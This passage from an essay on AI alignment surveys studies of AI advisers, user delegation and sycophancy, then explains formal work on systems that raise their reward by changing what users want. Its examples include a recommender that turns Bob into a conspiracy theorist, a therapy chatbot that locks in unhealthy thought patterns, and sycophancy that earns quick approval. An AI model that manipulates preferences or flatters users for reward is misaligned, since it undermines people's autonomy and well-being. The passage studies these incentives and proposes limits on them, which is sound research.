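In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) looked at what would make people accept more help. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the participant's values favoured but gave reasons the participant cared about less. Another gave reasons the participant cared about but recommended the opposite option. The third recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons the participant cared about.

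Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but reached the other conclusion, choosing it 40% of the time. This seems to conflict with the finding that a majority preferred a sycophantic assistant. The results may differ because these dilemmas were somebody else's, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk about their own lives. People may find it easier to welcome a different conclusion when it doesn't reflect on them.

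The participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three 12% of the time when the task was to consult an adviser, and 38% of the time when it was to let one act on their behalf, even though one had been built to match their values. The tasks were hypothetical, so refusing had no consequences for them, and we can't conclude from their answers that delegating would leave them worse off. But Groll and Parry base obedience on a person's right to decide, so for them a refusal matters whether or not it is wise. On that view, an assistant that understands the diner's values perfectly would still need her permission to choose her lunch.

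### When a system can change what people want

All of these studies compare what people want with what is good for them, and treat both as fixed while the system runs. But Russell argued that a system such as a video recommender can earn more reward by changing what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. They write the person's reward as R_θ(s, a), where θ stands for the preferences, beliefs and moods with which the person evaluates things. An action a can change θ as well as the situation s.

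In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each further one is worth 100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so it shows them. It would do the same in any run longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count each click when it happens.

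Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, since every conspiracy theory would then be worth −100. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him indefinitely. The researchers call this lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences on the first day, when the patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after the patient might have begun to question them.

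A designer could instead make the system optimize only for the next step. Influencing Bob would then count as a loss of 100, so the system would leave him alone. But Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. Sycophancy is probably an example, because agreement can earn approval immediately.

They compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change. All eight either reward influence that people may not want or make the system too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious definitions allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This protects Bob. But suppose the same numbers describe someone who dreads joining a choir and loves it after the first rehearsal. The rule would forbid a system from encouraging this person to join, because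 their initial preferences are against it. The mathematics is identical in the two cases, so preferentists need another way to distinguish coming to love something from being pushed into it.

The paper proves results about incentives but doesn't measure anyone's preferences, so it doesn't show how much real systems change people. In the three-week study, participants with the sycophantic assistant became relatively more inclined to ask it for advice, which is a modest hint of such change. A developer that rewarded return visits would gain from this shift even if no one had planned it.

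In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that systems will influence people and propose limits on how. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through goals and commitments to lasting values, and as partly formed by the tools people use. A system would try to increase a person's well-being within five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system keeps conflict between the layers of a person's preferences below a set limit. |
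| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person does not regret what happened by more than a set amount. |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy. |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the person's preferences do not grow. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps options open. |

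Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because he would approve of his conversion once it had happened. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories are false and the system can detect this. But an advertising campaign that made the diner want soup every day might involve no false beliefs, and she might look back on it happily, so bounded influence is the constraint most likely to stop it.

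That constraint limits the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and without it, both at each step and added up over time. Suppose the diner would have rated soup 4 out of 10, and the campaign raises this to 5, where it stays. The distance is 1 every week, so the total reaches a limit of 10 after ten weeks, even though the rating hasn't changed since the first. Taken literally, the formula penalises a small lasting change more than a larger one that fades, and it would eventually rule out the choir too. Counting only new changes would fix this.

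Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction, because it would count recovery as influence to be limited. Their framework is a sketch without experiments, and they acknowledge that somebody has to decide which changes are improvements. It also aims at a person's true well-being, which includes objective parts of flourishing that a desire theorist would dispute. For the diner, the natural baseline is what she would want if she had never used the assistant. After she has ordered through it for months, neither she nor the assistant can easily determine what that would be.
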